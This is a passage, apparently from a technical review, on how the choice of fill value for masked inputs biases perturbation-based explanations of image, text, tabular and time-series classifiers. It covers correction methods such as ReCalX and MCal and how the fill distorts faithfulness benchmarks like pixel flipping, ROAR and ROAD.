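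ConvAD removes the need to choose a pixel colour, but it still uses a fill value, zero, inside the network. Zero is probably a better choice there, because zeros are common inside many convolutional networks, where they mean that a filter didn't find its pattern. But this marks the feature as absent rather than unknown, so ConvAD would probably treat a hidden peak much as it would treat a null region.

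Some of the hidden content can also leak through, because the algorithm as written runs the first convolution on the complete image. ResNet-50's first filter is 7 pixels wide, so its window can cover six hidden columns and one visible one. With τ at 0, the setting in all the experiments, the output for that window stays on. If the masked pixels are scattered, almost every window contains something visible, so few outputs are switched off. Chanchal and colleagues acknowledge this leakage.

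ConvAD was tested on three convolutional networks, with 150 images from each of three photograph collections. For each image, ReX, LIME and Grad-CAM were used to look for a minimal set of pixels that keeps the original class. Each set was then pasted onto 100 plain backgrounds, and separately onto 100 photographs of other classes, to count how often the network still predicted the original class.

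ConvAD's pixel sets did 30 to 40% better than the alternatives on average, and were up to 22% better at getting a different network to predict the same class. Leakage can't explain the result on new backgrounds, because the pasted images contain none of the hidden pixels. But when pasted onto other photographs, sets that had kept over 90% of the original confidence preserved the class only about 20% of the time.

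No fixed fill was consistently best across the networks and datasets. The overlap between pixel sets found with different fills scored 0.56 to 0.78, where 1 means identical, but their overlap with ConvAD's sets was at most 0.47. For a photograph of an ibex, the sets found with ordinary fills kept the answer "ibex" without including any of the animal, while ConvAD's set included part of it.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to ordinary fills. Each pixel set found with an ordinary fill only had to work with that fill, but was then tested on 100 other backgrounds. Sets that had to work with several fills at once, as in Kelly and Chockler's definition, would be a stronger baseline.

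### Correcting the confidence

ConvAD requires access to the network's internal layers. Correcting the output requires only the logits.

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the frequencies of the classes. For example, among all the inputs to which it gives "bee" a probability of 0.8, 80% should be bees. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, show how poor calibration on masked inputs distorts explanations. They start with everything masked, reveal a set of features S, and measure how much the classifier's average loss falls. The loss is −ln of the probability it gave to the correct class. The fall has three parts:

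v(S) = D(P_Y ‖ f_∅) + I(f_S; Y) − CE(f_S)

The first part is the KL divergence between the true class frequencies and the output for a fully masked input. It is zero if the two are equal. The second is the mutual information, which is how much knowing the output reduces uncertainty about the class when only S is visible. The third is the calibration error of that output.

In the peak example, seeing the peak's region provides 0.43 units of information about the class. If the fill is a null region, the classifier outputs 0.095 for the fully masked input, although the base rate is 0.5. This mismatch adds 0.53, so the region appears to provide 0.96 units, more than twice the information it contains.

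Decker and colleagues also derive a limit on the error in a single explanation, but it is too loose to be useful. It includes the term √(8 ln(1/δ)), where δ is the probability that the limit fails. For a δ of 5%, this term is 4.9, but the mean squared difference between two sets of Shapley values can't exceed 4 anyway when the outputs are probabilities.

Their correction, ReCalX, divides the logits by a number T, called the temperature, before the softmax. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. ReCalX uses a different T for each of ten masking levels, such as 0–10% or 10–20% of the input. Decker and colleagues chose each T using 200 labelled inputs, with ten masked copies of each. The table shows the largest calibration error at any masking level for ImageNet photographs with zeros as the fill.

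| Network | Uncorrected | One temperature, from unmasked photographs | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| ViT | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |

A temperature chosen on complete photographs made the vision transformer worse. Most of the image networks were least reliable at high masking levels, but ResNet-50 was least reliable at low ones, so one temperature isn't enough.

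The explanations also became more stable under small changes to the input and better at identifying the features that a model's performance depends on. On an electricity dataset, retraining without the three highest-ranked features raised the loss by 33% with ReCalX's ranking and 24% with the original ranking.

However, ReCalX divides every logit by the same positive number, which can't change their order. If black patches make the classifier label a visible tumour "healthy", the label after ReCalX is still "healthy", only with a different confidence.

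### Correcting the class

MCal, which Sridhar and colleagues published in March 2026, can change the class as well. If z is the list of logits for m classes, MCal replaces it with

R(z) = Wz + b

where W is an m by m table of weights and b is a list of m constants. This is called an affine map. It can stretch the logits, shift them and mix them with each other, while the classifier itself stays as it was.

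Suppose a masked scan has logits of 0.85 for "healthy" and 0 for "tumour", which give probabilities of 70% and 30%. If W leaves the logits unchanged and b adds 1.25 to "tumour", the probabilities become 40% and 60%, and the answer changes to "tumour".

To find W and b, Sridhar and colleagues run the classifier on complete inputs and on masked copies. They then minimise the average of

−ln softmax_c(Wz′ + b)

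where z′ is the list of logits for the masked copy and c is the class that the classifier chose for the complete input. This teaches MCal to predict the original answer from the masked logits. It needs no correct labels, but it also learns from the classifier's mistakes.

This objective is convex, so the search can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. If r = Wz′ + b, the loss for one pair is ln Σ exp(r_k) − r_c, which is convex in r because the first term is convex and the second is linear. Since z′ is fixed, r is linear in W and b, and a convex function of a linear expression is convex, so the loss is also convex in W and b. The objective is an average of these losses, and an average of convex functions is convex.

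Gradient descent can therefore approach the best possible fit from any starting point, though this guarantee covers only the training pairs. With four classes, MCal has 20 parameters to fit, and its training runs took at most five seconds. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it would have 1,001,000 parameters and could easily memorise the training pairs. Sridhar and colleagues suggest a simpler W for such cases, with one weight per class.

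Missingness bias generally depends on how much of the input is masked, so MCal fits a separate corrector for each masking rate. The experiments used 16 rates for images and ten for text and tables. During explanation, MCal applies the corrector for the nearest rate.

If every patch in sliding-window occlusion is the same size, every masked image gets the same corrector. For a classifier with a single logit, the correction is then az + b, which can't change the ranking of the patches as long as a is positive. LIME and SHAP compare inputs with different amounts masked, so their rankings can change.

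### How MCal compares with the alternatives

Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on eight medical datasets. A vision transformer classified brain scans, chest X-rays (CheXpert) and slides of breast tissue (BreakHis), with black patches as the fill. The language model Llama 3.1 8B answered exam questions (MedQA and MedMCQA) in which a placeholder replaced the hidden words. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, classified tabular data from hospital records (PhysioNet), breast tumours and fetal heart recordings (CTG), with column averages as the fill.

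The table gives the missingness bias, measured as the KL divergence between the predicted class frequencies with and without masking. Lower is better.

| Dataset | No correction | Other fill | Retrained | Changed architecture | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.0074 |
| CheXpert | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.027 | 0.150 | 0.0088 |
| BreakHis | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.022 | 0.154 | 0.0043 |
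| MedQA | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.0009 |
| MedMCQA | 0.189 | 0.259 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.0090 |
| PhysioNet | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.0056 | 0.081 | 0.0050 |
| Breast tumours | 0.102 | 0.144 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | 0.00002 |
| CTG | 0.106 | 0.070 | 0.0066 | 0.285 | 0.0034 |

MCal had the lowest bias on seven of the eight datasets. Retraining had the lowest on the brain scans, by a factor of 11, but did little to reduce the language model's bias. The "other fill", which used the average colour for images and deleted the words for text, increased the bias about as often as it reduced it.

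For the tabular data, the other fill was the column average, which the uncorrected test also used. The two columns of results should therefore differ only through random differences between masks, but they differ by up to 41%. This suggests that small differences in the results table mean little, though MCal's advantage over the uncorrected classifier is far larger.

Changing the architecture gave mixed results. Blocking attention to the masked patches in the vision transformer, a method modelled on Jain and colleagues' work, reduced the bias slightly on two image datasets and increased it on the brain scans. Using XGBoost's built-in support for missing values helped with PhysioNet, but roughly doubled the bias for breast tumours and nearly tripled it for CTG. XGBoost normally uses gaps in the training data to learn which branch to follow when a value is missing. Hospital records often have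 gaps, which may be why the built-in support helped with PhysioNet. The breast tumour and CTG tables are usually complete, so XGBoost may have had no gaps to learn from.

Sridhar and colleagues also compared MCal with temperature scaling. This measure counts only the top class, which temperature scaling can't change, so the results with temperature scaling should match the uncorrected ones. On seven datasets they nearly do, but on MedMCQA the paper reports 0.781 with temperature scaling and 0.189 without correction, a difference that ordinary temperature scaling can't produce.

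The comparison with retraining also favours MCal because MCal had a separate corrector for each masking rate, while one retrained network had to handle all of them. When Sridhar and colleagues used one corrector for all rates, it typically did worse than retraining. A retrained network with its own correctors might do better than either method alone.

### Is missingness bias superficial?

From these results, Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often a "superficial artifact" of the output rather than a deep fault in what the network has learned. Suppose black patches lower the tumour logit by 3 in every scan. The logit then falls from 2 to −1 for a scan with a visible tumour, and from −2 to −5 for a healthy one. This bias is superficial because adding 3 to the logit corrects both scans.

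Now suppose black patches push every scan's logit to −5, whether or not the tumour is visible. No correction of the logit can then separate the two kinds of scan. MCal's affine map can only use information that remains in the logits, so it returns the same answer for both.

The low KL figures are some evidence for the first case. If the masked logits contained nothing useful, MCal would assign every input to the same class, and with two equally common classes the KL divergence would be 0.69. But the figure can also be low when the logits contain little useful information, because wrong answers can cancel out in the class frequencies.

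Accuracy is a better test. On an artificial dataset with three classes, MCal raised accuracy on masked inputs from 59% to 93%, so the logits had kept most of the information. On MedQA, PhysioNet and the brain scans, Sridhar and colleagues report that accuracy with MCal was comparable or better at all masking rates. These results support their conclusion for these classifiers and fills, though they accept that the bias may be harder to correct in other kinds of model.

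MCal also changes what the explanation compares. The best possible corrector would return the probability of each original answer, given the masked logits. Much like conditional sampling, this approximates an average over what the hidden region could contain, but the average is coarser because it relies on a few logits instead of all the visible pixels.

In the peak example, the classifier assigns 47.5% of complete spectra to class A. With a null region in place of the peak, its output is 0.095 for every spectrum, and an ideal corrector would change this to 0.475. MCal would therefore change the meaning of the output from "the peak is absent" to "the peak is unknown", even though the fill had caused no error. The KL divergence wouldn't improve either, since every masked spectrum would still be assigned to class B.

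The corrected probabilities can also be too confident, because MCal learns from the class the classifier chose and not from its probability. Suppose a classifier gives "tumour" a probability of 0.6 for every complete scan in some group. The target for each masked copy is "tumour", so MCal learns to give "tumour" a probability close to 1 for those copies. Masking part of a scan would then seem to increase the evidence for a tumour. Sridhar and colleagues also fit a corrector for unmasked inputs, which avoids this mismatch but exaggerates the classifier's confidence on both masked and unmasked inputs.

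MCal is therefore most useful when the fill is crude and the user wants to know how much a region adds compared with not seeing it. For a comparison with a spectrum that has no peak, a plausible null region with uncorrected output is better.

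## How far does the fill change an explanation and the score it earns?

Choosing a better fill or correcting the classifier takes effort, so it helps to know how much the fill changes the results. The fill can change the explanation itself, and it can also change the results of tests that compare explanation methods, because most of those tests mask the input again.

### Same model, same method, different fill

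Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, kept the model and the explanation method fixed in each comparison and changed only the fill. They tested four methods on five tabular datasets, including card transactions, emails and motion-sensor readings. The methods were KernelSHAP, integrated gradients, and two that pass scores backwards through a network (DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP). To judge each explanation, they replaced the features it ranked highest with random noise and measured how far the model's performance fell.

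No fill was best everywhere. A constant, a blur, samples of the training data, and the original values plus Gaussian noise usually worked well. Values drawn uniformly from each feature's range often did little better than chance, as did the record furthest from the one under study. Haug and colleagues suspect these two fills produce records unlike any real ones. Uniform values had done well in Sturmfels and colleagues' tests on photographs, so a fill that suits one kind of data may not suit another.

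The good result for Gaussian noise shows that such a score may be a poor measure of neutrality. This fill is centred on the original value, so it removes little information. For a linear model, integrated gradients gives w(x − b), which here is the weight times a random number, so the sign of the attribution is random. Ranking features by the size of their attributions could still be useful, because larger weights tend to give larger attributions.

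*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) makes a similar comparison using the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that imitate convection in the atmosphere. It repeated integrated gradients on the same network, but replaced the fixed reference with real states close to the one under study, and the attributions changed considerably. According to the paper, neither version is wrong, since nearby states show how the forecast depends on small, realistic changes, while a distant reference shows the effect of a large one. It warns that a variable may look important only because its value is far from the reference.

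The reference also determines where integrated gradients measures the gradient. Sarpong and Commey point out that a straight line from zero to a real input may begin far from the training data, where training has not constrained the gradients. Part of the attribution then reflects the network's behaviour on inputs it was never meant to handle.

### Does a smaller explanation mean a better network?

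The fill can also distort comparisons between networks. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, used ReX on 15 image classifiers and 1,000 ImageNet photographs to find a minimal set of pixels that preserves each network's answer. The average set covered 5% of the image for one large ConvNeXt network and 25% for an Inception network. Wrong answers needed larger sets than correct ones.

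Kelly and colleagues filled everything else with zeros after preprocessing, and they acknowledge that this makes "virtually every mutant" an out-of-distribution input. They therefore also read the size of the set as a sign of how well a network copes with such images. That is reasonable, but it makes the size harder to interpret. Inception may need a quarter of the photograph because it uses more evidence, or because it takes that much to outweigh the zeros.

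Training alone can change this tolerance. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) compared two ResNet-50 networks. The one trained on photographs with much more elaborate alterations still gave the right class a high probability when the average colour covered much of the picture, but the other did not. Repeating the ReX comparison with a second fill would show how much of the difference between ConvNeXt and Inception comes from the zero fill.

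### Pixel flipping

The usual test of an explanation is pixel flipping. We mask the highest-ranked part of the input, then the next, and record the probability of the original class after each step. If the ranking is right, the probability should fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is a good score. This is the popular "deletion" test. We can also mask the lowest-ranked parts first, and then the probability should stay high as long as possible. The "insertion" test starts with an image made only of fill and restores the highest-ranked parts first.

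For the classifier 2x₁ + 3x₂ from the first section and the input (0.9, 0.5), occlusion ranks x₁ first with a fill of zeros and x₂ first with a fill of (0.6, 0.1). To show how the fill affects the test, the table gives the score before masking, after masking one feature and after masking both.

| Fill used in the test | x₁ masked first | x₂ masked first |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3.3, 1.5, 0 (average 1.6) | 3.3, 1.8, 0 (average 1.7) |
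| (0.6, 0.1) | 3.3, 2.7, 1.5 (average 2.5) | 3.3, 2.1, 1.5 (average 2.3) |

Lower scores are better, so each ranking does best on the test that uses its own fill. This comparison is circular, so we can't use it to tell which fill gave the better explanation.

*Back to the Baseline* proves a more general version for linear models. Replacing a feature with zero changes the score by wx, so methods that calculate wx, such as occlusion and integrated gradients with a zero reference, give the best rankings. If the test adds random noise to the feature instead, the size of the change depends on w but not on x, so methods that use only the gradient do best.

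The same paper compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs and found that their ranking in the deletion test changed greatly with the fill. The ranking in the insertion test was more stable because insertion starts from pure fill, and 80% of the score builds up while the image is still unlike the training data. This is a flaw in the test, since a method can score well by quickly making the image resemble the training data.

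### Black patches in a breast scan

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) ran the deletion test on a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant". They hid patches in four ways. The "black" and "white" fills were 10 standard deviations below and above the mean, outside the range of any test scan. The third fill was the lowest value in the scan, and the fourth approach, attention masking, made the network ignore the patch. The table gives the average confidence for a random order and three of the explanation methods, with lower values being better.

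| Order of masking | Black | White | Lowest value in scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

The best method beat a random order by only 0.009 with black patches, compared with 0.176 with attention masking. The results with black patches are all close to one third. We would expect that average if a few black patches made the network give the same output for every scan, and the test would then measure almost nothing about the explanations.

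Extreme fill values seem to have caused most of the problem that Poolpol and colleagues attribute to fixed fills in general. In their results, filling with the lowest value in the scan, which is also a constant, separated the methods nearly as well as attention masking. The network classified only 57% of the test scans correctly, so a more accurate one might respond differently.

### What the shape of a mask reveals

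In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain (ROAR), which avoids testing a network on fills it never saw in training. For each explanation method, they masked the highest-ranked pixels in every image, trained a new network on the masked images and measured its accuracy. Because the new network was trained with the fill, a large drop in accuracy should mean that the masking removed important pixels. But ROAR requires a new network for every method and every amount of masking, and the new network can learn to classify images from the mask itself.

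*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the classes are "object on the left" and "object on the right". A good explanation identifies the object, which is then masked. A new network trained on the masked images can still classify every image correctly from the position of the mask, so the explanation gets a terrible score even though it was correct.

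To measure this effect, they trained a network on the masks alone, with no pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, compared with 85% for a network given the complete photographs.

The problem can be written as an identity:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

Here I is mutual information, x′ is the filled image, C is the class and M is the mask. The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information about the class that the image adds once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information the mask gives by itself, and the third is what the mask would still add once the filled image is known.

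In the left-or-right example, the mask reveals one bit, and the remaining pixels reveal nothing. If the fill is grey, anyone can see the mask in the image, so the third term is 0 and the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the fill hides the mask perfectly, the third term is 1 and the total is 0, the correct value.

Training on random masks also avoids this problem, because their shapes are unrelated to the class. Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, trained one network with random pixels and squares set to zero, then used zeros for pixel flipping. They scored each method by the area between its two curves (lowest-ranked pixels first minus highest-ranked first). A random order scores 0. On photographs of food, integrated gradients scored 11.6 with an ordinary network and 67.7 with the network trained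 on masks, while a squared version of SmoothGrad, previously the highest scorer, stayed at about 31.

The methods that give negative scores to evidence against the class improved most. Masking such evidence should raise the logit, and it did in the network trained with zeros. In the ordinary network, the logit fell from the start, probably because the damage from the zeros outweighed the benefit. But the explanations came from two different networks, so the fill may not account for the whole change.

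### Filling each pixel from its neighbours

Rong and colleagues preferred to make the mask hard to see. Their test, Remove and Debias (ROAD), uses pixel flipping without retraining and fills the removed pixels by noisy linear imputation, the two-dimensional counterpart of SpecReX's line with noise.

Each missing pixel must equal a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each, which add up to 1. Some neighbours may also be missing, so their values are unknowns in the same equation. A hundred missing pixels therefore give a hundred linear equations with a hundred unknowns, which a computer can solve together quickly because each equation involves only a few pixels.

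In a single row, each pixel has two neighbours with a weight of 1/2 each. Suppose the row is 0.2, a, b, 0.8, with a and b missing. The equations are

a = (0.2 + b) / 2
b = (a + 0.8) / 2

Substituting the second equation into the first gives a = 0.3 + a/4, so a = 0.4 and b = 0.6. The filled values lie on a straight line between the visible pixels; in two dimensions, they form a smooth surface across the gap. Each filled value is an average of its neighbours, so before noise is added, no filled pixel can be brighter than the brightest visible pixel around the gap or darker than the darkest.

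Without noise, though, a network could learn to detect the fill, because 0.4 is exactly halfway between 0.2 and 0.6, and real pixels are rarely the exact average of their neighbours. Rong and colleagues therefore add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the two random numbers are 0.05 and −0.08, the row becomes 0.2, 0.45, 0.52, 0.8. The first filled pixel, 0.45, no longer equals the average of its neighbours, which is 0.36. A network the researchers trained to pick out filled pixels was almost never wrong with a fixed colour but made many more mistakes with this fill.

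They then ranked eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10. The table shows how well different versions of the test agreed, as a rank correlation where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Versions compared | Fixed colour | Noisy linear |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked first and lowest-ranked first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Highest-ranked first and lowest-ranked first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
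| With and without retraining, highest-ranked first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, lowest-ranked first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When masked pixels were filled with a fixed colour, the method that scored best depended on the order of masking. Of four versions of integrated gradients, the SmoothGrad version scored worst when the highest-ranked pixels were masked first and best when the lowest-ranked were. The new fill removed that contradiction. It also made retraining largely unnecessary, which cut the time to test one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

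This is much better evidence for interpolation with noise than SpecReX's comparison with SHAP, because Rong and colleagues changed only the fill. However, it is only evidence of consistency, since two versions of a test can give the same wrong answer.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) gives one reason to doubt the ROAD score. Smoothing existing attribution maps improved the score in most comparisons, although smoothing adds no information about the network. The width of the gaps may explain this. If the masked pixels are scattered, interpolating from their neighbours almost restores them, just as interpolating a single reading in a spectrum removes almost nothing. Smoothing gathers the masked pixels into larger gaps, which hide more of the image.

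ROAD's fill relies on neighbouring values being similar, which is true of images and spectra but not of a table of patient records, where the order of the columns is arbitrary. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes ROAD as suitable only for images because of this reliance, but that overlooks spectra.

### Why two versions of one test disagree

Blücher and colleagues used pixel flipping on 100 ImageNet photographs to rank five attribution methods and a random order. They ran the test in 40 setups, combining five fills, four patch sizes and two networks. Across these setups, masking the patches rated most important first gave 17 different rankings, and masking those rated least important first gave 23. In one comparison of three methods, integrated gradients came first or last depending on the fill and the order of masking.

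To sort these results, they masked patches in random order and averaged the probability of the original class as the masking progressed. They call this average the reference-out-of-model-scope (R-OMS) score. A low score means that the probability drops early, which they interpret as a sign that the masked images are outside the range the network can handle.

This score, R, is also what a random explanation gets in pixel flipping, so it limits how much better a good one can score. When the highest-ranked patches are replaced first, the lowest possible average is 0, so an explanation can beat the random one by at most R. When the lowest-ranked are replaced first, the highest possible average is 1, so the limit is 1 − R. An R of 0.1 from black patches would leave the first test almost no room to separate good explanations from bad ones, and an R of 0.8 from a diffusion model would leave the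 second little room.

The breast MRI results fit this account well. The random row in that table gives R, and the best method's lead over that row grows as R increases, from 0.009 to 0.077, 0.153 and 0.176.

Blücher and colleagues therefore add the two gains together. If H is the average with the highest-ranked patches first and L is the average with the lowest-ranked first, then

(R − H) + (L − R) = L − H

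so R cancels. This combined score gave 7 rankings instead of 17 or 23, and the remaining differences were mostly among the weaker methods. *Back to the Baseline* tried it with more methods and fills and found that the disagreement didn't disappear entirely.

R is less convincing as a measure of how good a fill is. A diffusion model had the highest R, but an inpainter that repaints half a freight car also keeps the original class. A perfect null region over the peak in the earlier example lowers the probability of class A from 0.947 to 0.095, which would give it a low R even though it worked as intended.

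### One class passes the test and the other fails

The combined score can still hide large differences between classes. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) applied L − H, which they called the "degradation score", to four time series datasets. They tested six kinds of fill and a range of constants, with two networks and five attribution methods.

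They also calculated a class-adjusted score, which is the average score minus half the difference between the two classes' scores. When the classes are the same size, this equals the lower of the two classes' scores, so we can recover both from the published averages. The table shows the recovered scores for one network (InceptionTime) and one method (occlusion).

| Data and fill | Average score | Worse class | Better class |
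|---|---|---|---|
| FordB, Gaussian noise | 0.182 | 0.026 | 0.338 |
| FordB, zeros | 0.103 | 0.015 | 0.191 |
| FordA, zeros | 0.205 | −0.001 | 0.411 |

For FordA, the test worked for only one class, and for the other the order of masking made no difference. The average over the two classes still suggests a moderately good explanation. The fills with the best averages often had the largest gaps between classes.

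Baer and colleagues suspect that networks associate particular fill values with particular classes, so that masking pushes one class towards the other but not the reverse. The peak example would show the same difference between classes even with a perfect null region. A class A spectrum changes class when we mask the peak, but a class B spectrum has no peak and stays in B whatever we mask, so every explanation of it scores 0, whether right or wrong. The class difference therefore doesn't prove that the fill is faulty, but it does mean this fill can't test explanations for B.

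### Testing an explanation with its own fill

Blücher and colleagues also measured the circularity directly. They calculated Shapley values for ResNet-50 with four fills and tested each set of values with all four. The table shows how far each explanation's combined score fell below the score of the explanation made with the same fill as the test.

| Fill used for the explanation | Tested with average colour | Tested with random training image | Tested with a colour from the photograph | Tested with nearby pixels |
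|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 0 | 0.065 | 0.007 | 0.070 |
| Random training image | 0.001 | 0 | −0.002 | 0.048 |
| A colour from the photograph | 0.011 | 0.061 | 0 | 0.062 |
| Nearby pixels | 0.044 | 0.072 | 0.036 | 0 |

The explanation made with the same fill as the test came first in three of the four tests and was within 0.002 of first in the other. Blücher and colleagues find the results reassuring because, in the test with nearby pixels, even the worst Shapley values scored 0.40, while the best competing method scored 0.35. That supports their preference for Shapley values but doesn't help someone choose a fill, since the explanation made with nearby pixels came first in its own test and last in the other three.

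*BEE* (2024) deliberately uses this dependence by searching for references that give the best score on a chosen test. Uniform random references worked best for deletion and normally distributed ones for insertion. If each test has its own best reference, a high score may show only that the explanation suits the test.

### Data with known answers

One remedy is to build data for which the correct explanation is known. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) generated series of 150 random points and added one feature, such as a pulse or a sine wave, at a random position. The feature was taller or longer in class 1 than in class 0. They then compared the degradation score with how well each explanation located the feature.

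The two measures gave largely contradictory results. Explanations located the feature better in class 1 for seven of the eight datasets, but the degradation score was higher for class 0 in six. For individual series, the average correlation between the measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

Either measure could be misleading here. We know where the feature is, but not which part of it the network uses. For a sudden change in level, the network might use only the edges, as Baer and colleagues point out. The masking test could mislead because every series in the training data contained a feature, so training didn't determine which class the network should give to a series without one. SpecReX's simulated spectra avoid this second problem by including a third class that lacks the relevant peaks.

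The noise fill may also have been too strong. Its standard deviation was 1, the same as the original background's, but the researchers rescaled each series before masking it. A series with a step of height 2 covering 60 of its 150 points has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so rescaling reduces the background's standard deviation to about 0.7. The fill's standard deviation would then be about 40% higher than that of the background around it.

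Some benchmarks assume a particular fill when they calculate the correct attributions. *XAI-Units* uses zero by default, which favours methods that use the same reference. Logical formulas don't require this choice, because a variable that is true can only change to false. In *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025) compared the output of several tools with the exact responsibility of each variable, and their own tool, B-ReX, came closest.

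However, B-ReX is designed to estimate responsibility, and SHAP is not. In the formula "x and (y or z)" with all three variables true, ReX's definition gives x a responsibility of 1, and y and z 1/2 each because either can stand in for the other. As shares of the total, these are 50%, 25% and 25%. With all three false as the baseline, the exact Shapley values are 67%, 17% and 17%. Even exact Shapley values would therefore get less than full marks in this benchmark, so the definition of importance can favour a method, as the fill can.

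### Several fills and better controls

When no known answer exists, researchers can report a table like Blücher and colleagues' and ignore the cells where the same fill was used to make and test the explanation. The remaining cells show which explanations still score well when tested with other fills. In that table, explanations made with random training images lost 0.016 on average when the test used a different fill, while the other three kinds lost between 0.045 and 0.051.

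Baer and colleagues recommend reporting each class separately and using fills that push the classifier towards different classes. In the peak example, a fill without a peak would test explanations for class A, and a fill with a peak would test those for class B.

Masking in random order is a useful minimum control, provided it uses the same fill as the real test. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* shows that random masks can change a prediction even when most of the image is still recognisable. It also reports that existing tests often fail to separate real attribution maps from random ones.

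Random patches are more scattered than important ones, and this difference reversed the result in one of Balasubramanian and Feizi's tests. A stricter control would move the explanation's mask elsewhere in the image without changing its shape, or use a mask from another image. If these control masks lower the output as much as the originals do, averaged over many images, the drop probably comes from the fill or the mask's outline rather than from what the mask hides.
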